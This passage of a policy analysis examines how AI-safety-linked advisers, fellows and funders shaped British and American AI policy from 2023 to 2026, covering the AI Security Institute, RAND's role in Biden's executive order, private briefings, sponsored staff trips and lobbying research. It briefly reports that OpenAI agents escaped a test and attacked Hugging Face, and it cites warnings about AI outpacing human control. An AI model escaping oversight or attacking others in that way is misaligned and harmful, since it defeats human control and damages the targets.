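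Hogarth agreed not to take part in procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to pass confidential information to his outside businesses. He stayed at Plural but withdrew from its investment decisions about companies directly within the taskforce's scope.

These terms are a sensible way to stop a chair from profiting from his own decisions. They do not address the other worry about the network, that its members want particular policies for moral reasons. Selling his shares would not change Hogarth's belief that AI might destroy humanity, which he had published two months before ministers appointed him.

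The taskforce promised that the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy would apply to all its appointments. Byline Times asked the department what that meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but got no response. The public announcements outlined what Hogarth had agreed to, but not what the department had asked of Christiano.

### Why the government's priorities changed in 2023

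The British government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023. Politico Europe noted that it gave existential risk only four words, describing it as high in impact and low in probability. By September Sunak was talking about existential risk in speeches, and his government had decided to devote the summit to frontier AI. Politico Europe argued that advisers who sympathised with effective altruism and Sunak's close contact with the heads of AI companies had helped cause this shift. A government spokesperson disputed the movement's influence.

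The UK government's priorities changed more than its stated view of the danger. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2023, still described a complete loss of control over AI as "the most unlikely but extreme risk", much as the white paper had, and said the institute would also study bias and misinformation. But the government now had a research team and an international summit to deal with a risk it had barely mentioned in March.

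The taskforce's advisers probably did not start this, because the government committed the £100 million two months before it appointed Hogarth and five months before it announced the board. Ministers may have chosen Hogarth because they were already worried. He could still have changed how the taskforce spent the money. According to Politico Europe, ministers first intended the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability, and the emphasis on safety came with Hogarth. In September the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce* left work on British capability and public services for "the coming months".

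AI companies had made contact with Downing Street earlier. *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation (Dunn, 2026), traces some of this contact to Henry de Zoete, an adviser who arrived there in 2022. De Zoete told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played Sunak a convincing voice deepfake.

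Company lobbying is not a wholly separate explanation, however, because the network has financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies also wanted different things. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government's focus on safety was putting people off AI.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 helps explain the timing. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, told Politico Europe that groups like his had petitioned the government for years and that he was not sure they had become any better at it. Their arguments had a much larger audience once ministers could try the technology themselves. But ChatGPT does not explain why Britain chose to concentrate on frontier AI, because the European Union had it too and carried on with an AI Act that classifies systems mainly by their use, in welfare or transport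 for example.

Sunak's own ambitions are probably part of the explanation. Britain had no leading foundation model of its own, and Dunn argues that this left Sunak little choice but to have the country convene international discussions. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, defended the summit's focus by saying that nobody had yet done in-depth international work solely on frontier AI. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh replied in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that many well-funded organisations already worked on catastrophic risk. He thought the government should have used the summit to help people already harmed by automated decisions on matters such as welfare payments.

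ChatGPT and Sunak's ambitions probably created the opportunity, and people from the network were unusually well prepared to take it because they had researchers ready to join the government and a list of dangers to test for. Checking the claim properly would require internal documents, such as the shortlists for the advisory posts and early drafts of the summit's agenda.

### From the AI Safety Institute to the 2026 taskforce

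The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Hogarth and the advisory board stayed on. Labour won power in July 2024, and in February 2025 the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

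In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He had brought the institute's work closer to the network's priorities while publicly opposing the network's gloomier members. Critics who feared that catastrophic risk would crowd out work on discrimination can cite this decision. But the reason Kyle gave for it was that scientists should not be deciding what counts as bias.

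Prime ministers have also had personal advisers on AI. Clifford advised both Sunak and Keir Starmer, as did Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, although Hassabis held no comparable post. According to Dunn, Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but in November 2024 he told Starmer's cabinet how AI could help the government. Starmer's ministers had just discovered how hard their jobs were and wanted economic growth and cheaper public services. Sunak and Starmer pursued different policies with advice from the same two men, so the prime ministers' own aims must have mattered a great deal.

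*PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Clifford left in July 2025 for personal reasons. Starmer replaced him with Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who kept that job and reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary. Leung has closer links to the network than Clifford does. Her GovAI staff profile, *Jade Leung*, describes her as a co-founder of the research group, which Senator Ted Cruz later accused of acting as a foreign agent, and still lists her as an affiliate. She had also led OpenAI's work on governance, so the prime minister's main adviser on AI had worked for both the network and a company whose models the institute tests.

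The institute depends on AI companies to give it voluntary access to their models. In 2025 it started the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic and Amazon among the backers and Bengio among the advisers. Sharing a research fund with a company it tests gives the institute a reason not to offend that company, even if the research is good.

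Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department within days, and the AI Security Institute moved to his new central office. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reported that a new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce would use AI to improve public services and encourage economic growth. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, is a former government chief scientific adviser. Its head, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant in Downing Street before he ran both the 2023 taskforce and the institute. In August de Zoete became director of the institute, which he had helped establish, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

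These are mostly people who have advised or worked for several governments. They belong to a small circle, made up more of Whitehall insiders than of effective altruists. This will matter more if the taskforce gains real power. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, want ministers to let it give orders to other departments and spend money with fast-tracked approval. It would then need clearer lines of responsibility, because under the government's announcement Vallance is chair, the AI minister leads the unit, and the unit reports to both that minister and the head of the civil service.

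In November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham about the risks of AI systems that build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute's officials were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. On 30 November Burnham cited the letter to a committee of MPs. He called for an international agreement and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed largely peripheral for him when he took office.

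The letter is better evidence of influence than anything from 2023, because Burnham gave it as a reason for his warning. He was also responding to a cyberattack that had disrupted the welfare ministry the week before, in which he believed the attackers had used AI. He asked the institute to publish the letter, so opponents could read the advice and dispute it, which nobody outside government could do with the briefings Sunak received.

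### RAND and Biden's executive order

In the United States, a similar dispute concerns President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on returning to office. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training exceptionally powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order, including these reporting rules. RAND confirmed that its researchers had taken part and said its purpose is to share research and expertise with policymakers.

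RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had already claimed some credit. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week. A chief executive has good reason to praise his staff's influence, and informing a decision is less than drafting it. But RAND did not deny its role, so the evidence that it worked on the text is firmer than the evidence that any Horizon fellow worked on a bill.

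The evidence that the funder shaped the order is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants in 2023, of $5.5 million and $10 million, and the order's reporting rules matched Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophic risk. But it may equally have funded RAND because Matheny and his colleagues already shared that concern. To show that the grants shaped the order, a critic would have to find a provision that RAND would not have proposed without them.

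Matheny's positions raise a separate question about how advisers are selected. He had worked in Biden's White House before he joined RAND, so RAND was advising his former colleagues. He once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In autumn 2023 he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. He left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic, but by then Biden had signed an order that applied to the company.

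Alstott's work in 2023 shows how small the group of advisers could be. In April he was circulating a licensing plan among congressional staff. By the end of October he had testified to the Senate, become a partner of the British taskforce and worked on the executive order. Officials in several institutions may have thought they were getting separate expert advice when much of it came from the same person.

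### Disputed posts at the American institute

The Biden administration set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over plans to hire Christiano. Its unnamed sources feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. The next month, the Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety.

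Christiano was well qualified, since the institute's main task was to test advanced models and he had founded an organisation that did so. The staff's complaint was also reasonable, because companies accept NIST's measurements partly because they believe the agency has no cause to promote, and even a well-qualified appointee can weaken that belief. An open competition, with published reasons for the choice, would have given Christiano a better answer to his critics than his expertise alone.

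The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after Trump took office in 2025, and the new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the post after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic, which had refused to loosen safeguards on military and surveillance uses of its models. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* attributes that explanation to press reports rather than to the administration.

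Burns's removal was much harsher than Britain's treatment of Hogarth, who had owned part of Anthropic and kept his post by selling his shares. The administration could have asked Burns to sell any shares he held and stay out of decisions about his old employer. If the reports are right, it was less worried about bias in AI model testing than about a company it was in conflict with.

His successor, Chris Fall, who had run research agencies in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and temporarily put one of its own officials, Arvind Raman, in charge. By then the centre had little influence over some of the administration's main decisions. That month the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for reporting cybersecurity weaknesses. The centre later became the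 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Trump has also taken advice from people who oppose the network. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's chief AI adviser and continued to advise it from outside. In July 2026 he argued publicly that restrictions on Chinese AI models would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic. He may be right, but an investor advising the White House on technology raises the same questions Hogarth did about advisers' interests and how they are chosen. Outside advisers also usually have to disclose less.

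### Advisers compared with fellows

Voters have someone to hold responsible for an official adviser. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the House of Commons in September 2026 about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Legislators can also question advisers directly. UK Parliament's transcript of one committee hearing lists Hogarth as a witness alongside the head of public policy at Stability AI, a company in which Hogarth had invested. No legislature routinely questions Horizon fellows, although voters can punish the senators who host them.

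Horizon recruits fellows more openly than governments choose advisers, since it advertises its fellowship and publishes its criteria, though the public may not be able to trace the money behind it. The British taskforce advertised its research jobs, and hundreds of people applied, but neither Hogarth nor the board members appear to have gone through a public competition. Public money pays for the advisers' work, but the public may never learn why one expert was chosen over another.

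A part-time adviser can help shape policy inside a department while still working for an outside organisation that wants to influence it. In 2023, for example, Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was due to spend one day a week in the technology department. Politico Europe reported that the think tank's main funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn set up. Whittlestone argued for more independent experts at the summit, to reduce the risk that companies would dominate it.

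Ministerial responsibility also means little if the minister cannot judge the advice. In June 2023 the technology department had one frontier AI researcher to check what outsiders told it. The institute has since given ministers far more expertise of their own, so they depend less on a few outside advisers. But much of that expertise came from the same companies and safety groups, so a minister who wants a second opinion still has to look elsewhere.

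Governments could choose advisers more widely without excluding the industry or the network. *Meet The Tech Insiders Advising UK Politicians* (Crowther, 2026) reports that Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind, now advises the British Treasury and says technology companies have "massively distorted" the debate. His example suggests that an adviser's former employer is a poor guide to their opinions. The 2023 board had security officials, AI researchers and a doctor, but nobody from a trade union or a civil rights group. Ministers could have added people from both without losing Bengio or Christiano, and published every member's interests as they did Hogarth's.

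## Private briefings and closed meetings

Fellows and official advisers hold posts that people can look up, but when a scholar spends an hour with a congressional aide, often nobody else learns that they met. Some of the network's private contacts were more open than others, depending on who knew about them, whether opponents could reply and what record they left.

### The licensing draft of April 2023

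On 19 April 2023 the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. He attached a detailed plan for requiring licences in order to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He described the plan as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

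RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had asked for privacy because the document "was not yet final". That is a fair reason to keep a draft private, but it doesn't fully explain the request about attribution, since an author can put his name on a draft. The staffers presumably knew who had written the plan, but anyone who later read it without his name would not have known to ask about his employer, RAND, which received an Open Philanthropy grant for research on AI risks that same month. Hiday said the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

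The public learned of the email about six months later, when Politico reported it. Until then, opponents could not challenge the plan's details, such as which models would need a licence. Others openly promoted licensing, including RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a public framework that September, although Congress has not enacted it. Comparing their text with Alstott's would be the simplest way to check whether they borrowed from him.

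The email is the only known record. The figure of 40 staffers comes from Alstott, and there is no public list of them.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. He closed them to the press and the public but did not keep them secret, and his office announced the guests. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta attended the first forum, along with union leaders, civil rights leaders and researchers, including Deborah Raji, one of the AI safety network's main critics. Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren both publicly objected to the forums being closed.

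One of the last forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposes most AI regulation, also attended. The network's opponents could therefore answer its arguments in person, which they could not do with Alstott's draft.

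Journalists were the most important people missing. Many guests' written statements are public, but there is no public transcript or video of the discussions. Readers can find out what Bourgon submitted, but not how senators reacted to it or whether Casado persuaded them to reject it. The two Horizon fellows whom Politico identified in photographs of the first forum, and any other aides in the room, heard discussions that were closed to reporters.

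Senators may ask more basic questions in private, where nobody can ridicule them for not knowing the answer. Schumer could have kept that benefit and still published a summary of each discussion.

The invitations may have mattered more than the secrecy. By Schumer's count, more than 60 senators came to the first forum. When civil rights groups held their own briefing later that month, Cory Booker of New Jersey was the only senator Politico named as attending. A majority leader can draw more senators than outside groups can, so being invited to his forum was an advantage.

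### Dinners and sponsored trips

According to Transformer, the AI Policy Leadership Network organises dinners and expert sessions for senior policymakers, as well as trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. One of its sponsors is the Foundation for American Innovation. In summer 2025, that think tank and Horizon co-hosted a reception in Washington for AI experts trying out policy work and people already in the field (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025).

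House aides who travel at a private sponsor's expense need the Ethics Committee's approval beforehand, and they must publicly file the sponsor's name, the agenda and the costs within 15 days of their return. If aides go to San Francisco with the AI Policy Leadership Network at a sponsor's expense, the public should be able to find out who paid and whom they met. The network's dinners are much harder to trace, because aides make no such filing after a dinner in Washington.

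Existing filings mostly concern universities and the technology industry. In spring 2026, an aide to the House Science Committee (House Committee on Ethics, 2026) and an aide to Representative Brian Jack (House Committee on Ethics) submitted filings for the same seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI filed the syllabus of a boot camp for congressional staff (Stanford HAI, 2025). The table compares these events with three industry trips.

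| Sponsor | Date and place | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Innovative Future Collective | June 2025, San Francisco | A drone company, a lecture at a conference for AI start-ups, a dinner with an AI safety researcher |
| Stanford HAI | August 2025 | Three-day course on AI |
| MIT and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | March–April 2026, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Talks, mostly by MIT staff, on subjects including national security, China, science and schools |
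| Software.org | April 2026, San Francisco area | Eight technology companies and two dinners with speakers |
| ITI Institute | May 2026, Austin | Tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and others |

None of these sponsors belongs to the AI safety network, whose members appear in the filings as guests on trips that others sponsored. The Innovative Future Collective's (2025) agenda, a copy of which is held by the U.S. House Clerk, began with lunch at the drone company Zipline. It also listed a working dinner with Dan Hendrycks at a restaurant that charged $62 per person. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 open letter on the risk of extinction from AI and had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

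The trip's sponsor had different connections. Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, found that 12 of the sponsor's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six had lobbied for AI companies or investors such as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. A political fundraising firm that works for Senate Democrats, including Schumer, set up the group. The group has also taken aides to London, New York and Los Angeles, and Moore notes that it publishes little about what they hear there.

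The Software.org trip shows how much a good filing can reveal. The trip's sponsor is a foundation linked to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. According to the U.S. House Clerk's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), the foundation invited nearly 90 House staff, many from committees that handle technology bills or from party leaders' offices. Eight House staff and nine Senate staff went. Of the 17, nine worked for Republicans and eight for Democrats.

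The foundation's own account, *Connecting the Dots*, describes meetings with companies, researchers and policy experts, but the hourly agenda shows that almost all the speakers on AI worked for technology companies or for businesses that might use their products. Some handled public policy or government affairs. The only speakers from a university or national laboratory were there to discuss quantum computing. No consumer group, union or AI safety organisation was on the programme.

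This imbalance seems to be common. Sludge reported in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) that the agendas of such trips typically don't include watchdog groups. Opponents of the sponsor's views can study the agenda afterwards and ask for their own meeting, but they can't respond during the trip. An agenda also lists only the topics and speakers, and people may not file their disclosures properly. The Campaign Legal Center complained in its *CLC Letter to House Ethics Committee re Travel Gift Enforcement* (2023) that the committee was failing to enforce its disclosure rules for members' travel.

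Timing alone can make a trip look more influential than it was. Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reported that a dozen aides returned from Austin four days before two representatives unveiled the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft was 269 pages long, so most of it was almost certainly written before the aides left. The trip was more likely to affect later amendments, because several of the aides worked for committees and offices that would help decide what happened to the bill.

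Legislators can also publicise trips themselves. In May 2026 the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission announced their two-day visit in a press release, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), so voters could learn about it without searching a database of ethics forms.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

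ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs British politicians in private and then asks them to support its position in public. It wants the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the campaign. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Kamal Ahmed (2026) reported for Fortune that more than 125 British lawmakers backed it by July 2026.

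By its own count, ControlAI had briefed more than 70 politicians by May 2025, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Dividing the number of signatories by this count would not give a success rate, because the two figures are more than a year apart and a politician can sign without a briefing. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, who also funds other parts of the AI safety network.

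Britain's lobbying register does not cover ControlAI's meetings with politicians, because the group's staff represent their own employer rather than outside clients, and mostly meet legislators who are not ministers. If neither side mentions a meeting, the public may not hear of it until the politician signs the group's statement.

When a politician signs a public statement, voters and opponents know who signed and what it said. A constituent can ask an MP to defend it, and a technology company can request a meeting to argue the other side. The meetings before the signature are more questionable, because the politician may have heard only one side and may not have been told that many AI researchers consider extinction very unlikely. Few groups have the resources to meet scores of legislators one at a time, and each signature makes the next easier to get.

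Readers of an unattributed draft don't know who wrote it. An aide could copy a paragraph into a bill, and the senator could defend it as the office's own. Critics could still find mistakes in the text, but they would have no reason to look for a conflict of interest, because they wouldn't know that an outside scientist had written it or who funded his employer.

The remedies are different too. Alstott could have published his plan under his own name once it was ready and named the people who had received earlier versions. ControlAI could publish the material it shows to politicians, and politicians could hear from someone who disagrees before they sign.

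Signing also commits a politician to much less than supporting a licensing law would. Berger told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities, which some people who fear superintelligence would oppose. The 125 names are therefore good evidence that many politicians worry about superintelligence, but weak evidence that they agree on what to do about it.

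### The meetings of September 2026

In 2026 American legislators began to seek out AI safety advocates. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention. He told New York magazine's Intelligencer, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that he had arranged to see one representative in Washington when other members began to drop in. They moved to a conference room and kept the door open, and about six members came through, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?"

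The public knows about this meeting because Soares described it to a reporter. His account did not name the members, and there are no known minutes or recordings. As an advocate, he has reason to make legislators sound eager, but other evidence supports him. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat whom Soares's book had persuaded of the danger, was already publicly demanding action. On 10 August, he and Representative Delia Ramirez led 19 members in asking the House speaker to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

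The legislators came to Soares that day, so nobody had to buy access for him. This weakens the complaint that private money buys access to government, but it does not mean the legislators heard a range of views. Soares believes superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. If a legislator asks him how much time is left, he will answer on the assumption that the danger is real, and the legislator would need to ask someone else whether it is. People who disagree with Soares could also ask for meetings, but they could not know what he had told the members.

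A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee soon held a much more open discussion, inviting five witnesses to a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Two of them, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, lead organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. A third, Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for forecasts in which AI rapidly escapes human control. The other two were a legal expert and a cybersecurity expert. An observer whom Zvi quotes was impressed by the witnesses and by how much the senators knew. He said one senator asked whether Congress should simply ban AI systems from building better versions of themselves.

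Anyone can watch the full video of the hearing, which lasts about two and a half hours, and opponents can quote the witnesses and answer them point by point. But Zvi found little discussion of the hearing on social media and suspected that few people wanted to sit through it.

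## Experiments and surveys on who influences legislators

A guest list is not enough to establish whether a briefing influenced a senator. Political scientists have investigated such influence with economic models, surveys of congressional staff and experiments on working legislators. They have mostly studied lobbyists and campaign donors, so only some of their findings apply to the AI safety network, whose fellows work inside congressional offices and bring no votes or donations.

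### How free labour changes an office's work

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This would be odd if they mainly wanted to persuade people or buy votes, since these legislators are already on their side. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mostly give like-minded legislators free help. To influence a bill, a legislator has to draft amendments, find allies and negotiate, and no legislator has enough staff to do this on every subject they care about. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can supply research, political intelligence and labour. The legislator can then get more done on that subject without changing their opinion.

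To illustrate how this could work with a fellow, suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week to divide between x hours of AI work and y hours of other work. It chooses the division that gives the highest value of x^0.25 · y^0.75. The exponents represent how much the office cares about each kind of work. Because they add up to 1, they also equal the share of its time that it gives to each, so it spends 10 hours on AI and 30 on other work. That division has a value of about 22.8, compared with 20 for an even split.

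A nonprofit now lends the office a fellow who works 40 hours a week, but only on AI. With 80 hours in total, the office would like to spend 20 on AI and 60 on other work, but only its own staff can do the other work, and they have 40 hours. The best it can do is leave AI to the fellow and move all its own staff to other subjects. Other work then gets 40 hours, and AI work quadruples from 10 hours to 40, although the office cares about AI as much as before.

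Much of the increase comes from restricting the fellow to AI. If the fellow could work on anything, the office would do 20 hours of AI work a week, a gain of 10 hours instead of 30. A funder who cares about one subject therefore has a strong reason to attach this kind of restriction, which Saunders-Hastings wants tax law to discourage.

Small amounts of help have less effect per hour. If the fellow came for only 10 hours a week, the office would cut its own AI work by 7.5 hours, so total AI work would rise by only 2.5 hours. Once the fellow works more than about 13 hours, the office has no AI time of its own left to cut, and each further hour adds a full hour of AI work.

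Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the office must contribute something to get the help. A fellow can draft an amendment, but a senator has to introduce it and an aide has to check it. Suppose the fellow can do three useful hours of AI work for every hour the permanent staff put in. The office would still spend 10 of its own hours on AI and 30 on other work, and the fellow would add 30 more on AI. In the general version of their model, an office willing to swap one subject for another would even cut its other work to get more help.

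The people who lose from such a cut would probably never know, because the office drops low-priority work. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying can make representation less equal without any legislator doing anything wrong. A senator may truthfully say that a fellow only helps with the office's own priorities, but the funder may still have changed what the office does.

Which offices a funder should choose depends on how much the offices themselves must contribute. If the fellow can work alone, an office that used to spend 5 hours a week on AI gains 35 hours, and one that spent 10 gains 30. With the three-for-one match, the first office gains 15 hours and the second gains 30. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies and on the most productive offices, such as those of committee leaders. The placement of Horizon fellows in the offices of Schumer's main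 partners on AI fits the matching version, but it does not show that a funder chose those offices.

The subsidy model also explains why groups without votes or campaign money get meetings. According to Hall and Deardorff, exchange theories have trouble explaining why legislators regularly seek out think tanks and other nonprofits that have nothing to trade. Such groups can offer credible research instead. Hall and Deardorff built the model to make sense of earlier findings and did not test it on new data, so it gives a plausible account of how fellows matter but does not prove that they do.

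### When a fellow changes what the office wants

The example keeps the office's priorities fixed, but a fellow who spends a year among a senator's aides could change them. If, for instance, the fellow convinced the office that AI deserves half its attention, both exponents would be 0.5. The table compares the possible outcomes in hours per week.

| Situation | AI work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
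| No fellow | 10 | 30 |
| Fellow who can work on anything | 20 | 60 |
| Fellow who can work only on AI | 40 | 40 |
| Fellow who adds three hours of AI work for each staff hour | 40 | 30 |
| Fellow who can work only on AI and changes the office's priorities | 40 | 40 |
| After a fellow leaves, priorities unchanged | 10 | 30 |
| After a fellow leaves, priorities changed | 20 | 20 |

An office that a fellow persuaded to prioritize AI and an office that only gained extra help divide their time in the same way while their fellows are there. After the fellows leave, the persuaded office spends 20 hours on AI work, while the other goes back to 10. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one, in the year after the placement. They would have to treat separately any offices that hired their fellows, because those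 offices kept the extra help.

Counting hours also doesn't show which policies the work supports. An office could spend 40 hours a week on a bill to license AI companies or on one to stop states from regulating them. Hall and Deardorff assume that the lobbyist and the legislator want the same thing, and they argue that an office can usually tell what a group wants from its testimony and public statements. They admit that the two may disagree about details, which would give the lobbyist a reason to mislead.

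This assumption is weakest for a legislator who, as Samuel Hammond described, wants to do something on AI but has not decided what, so the fellow has no settled aim to share. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind directly only when the legislator has weak preferences, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, a combination they consider uncommon. But their reasoning is about lobbyists who must choose which offices to spend time on. A fellow is already in the office every day, so arguing for one kind of bill over another takes little extra effort.

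### Who gets a meeting

It is hard to tell whether donations buy access, because donors tend to give to politicians they agree with, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that avoided this problem. In summer 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the representatives belonged to one party, and none had cosponsored the bill. For each meeting, the group recruited about a dozen local campaign donors.

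The group sorted similar offices into sets of three. One office in each set, chosen at random, received an email that called the visitors "local campaign donors", while the other two received an email that called them local constituents. The emails were otherwise the same, and CREDO's staff answered questions from a script so that they would not treat the offices differently.

| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
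|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label mainly affected whom the visitors met. Offices were only slightly more likely to offer a meeting of any kind to visitors described as donors, and chance could easily explain that gap. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap in meetings with chiefs of staff and above, since it would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. TIME reported that 86 offices agreed to meet, and the percentages imply that only eight members of Congress attended meetings, five with visitors described as donors and three with the others. The experiment is good evidence that the label helped, but because these numbers are small, it gives only a rough idea of how much.

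The emails included no claim that the visitors had given money to the representative in question. Offices may have hoped for future donations or assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman could not separate these explanations or show that better access had any effect. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several had never answered the emails. The bill never came to a vote.

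The experiment's relevance to the AI safety network depends on the reason for the effect. If offices were hoping for donations, it is relevant to philanthropists who also give to campaigns, but not to a fellow with a physics degree. If offices took a donation as a sign of knowledge or commitment, a scientist from RAND might benefit in the same way without giving anyone money. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying records, describes electoral support and policy information as the two things legislators need to succeed. The network's experts can offer policy information even if they have no electoral support to give.

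A fellow also doesn't have to go through the scheduler, who received CREDO's emails. Senior aides who would rarely make time for an outside group see their own office's fellow every day. The experiment shows how valuable a fellow's position is, since even small differences in access to those aides were worth measuring.

### What staff do with the information

For *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) presented 436 congressional staffers with an imaginary request in a 2017 survey, varying who was asking, what the person wanted and what evidence came with it. They asked whether the staffers would take the meeting, use the information and recommend action to the legislator. Donors and lobbyists were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting. Staffers were more willing to use information and recommend action when the information came from a think tank that shared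 their ideology.

The survey by Furnas and colleagues and Kalla and Broockman's field experiment measured different things, which may explain why their results on meetings seem to contradict each other. CREDO's emails went to real offices, which had to decide whose time to give to a meeting. Furnas and colleagues asked staffers what they would do, and few people like to admit that they favour donors, so the field experiment deserves more weight on this point. The survey is more informative about think tanks, because staffers have less reason to hide that they trust research from their own side.

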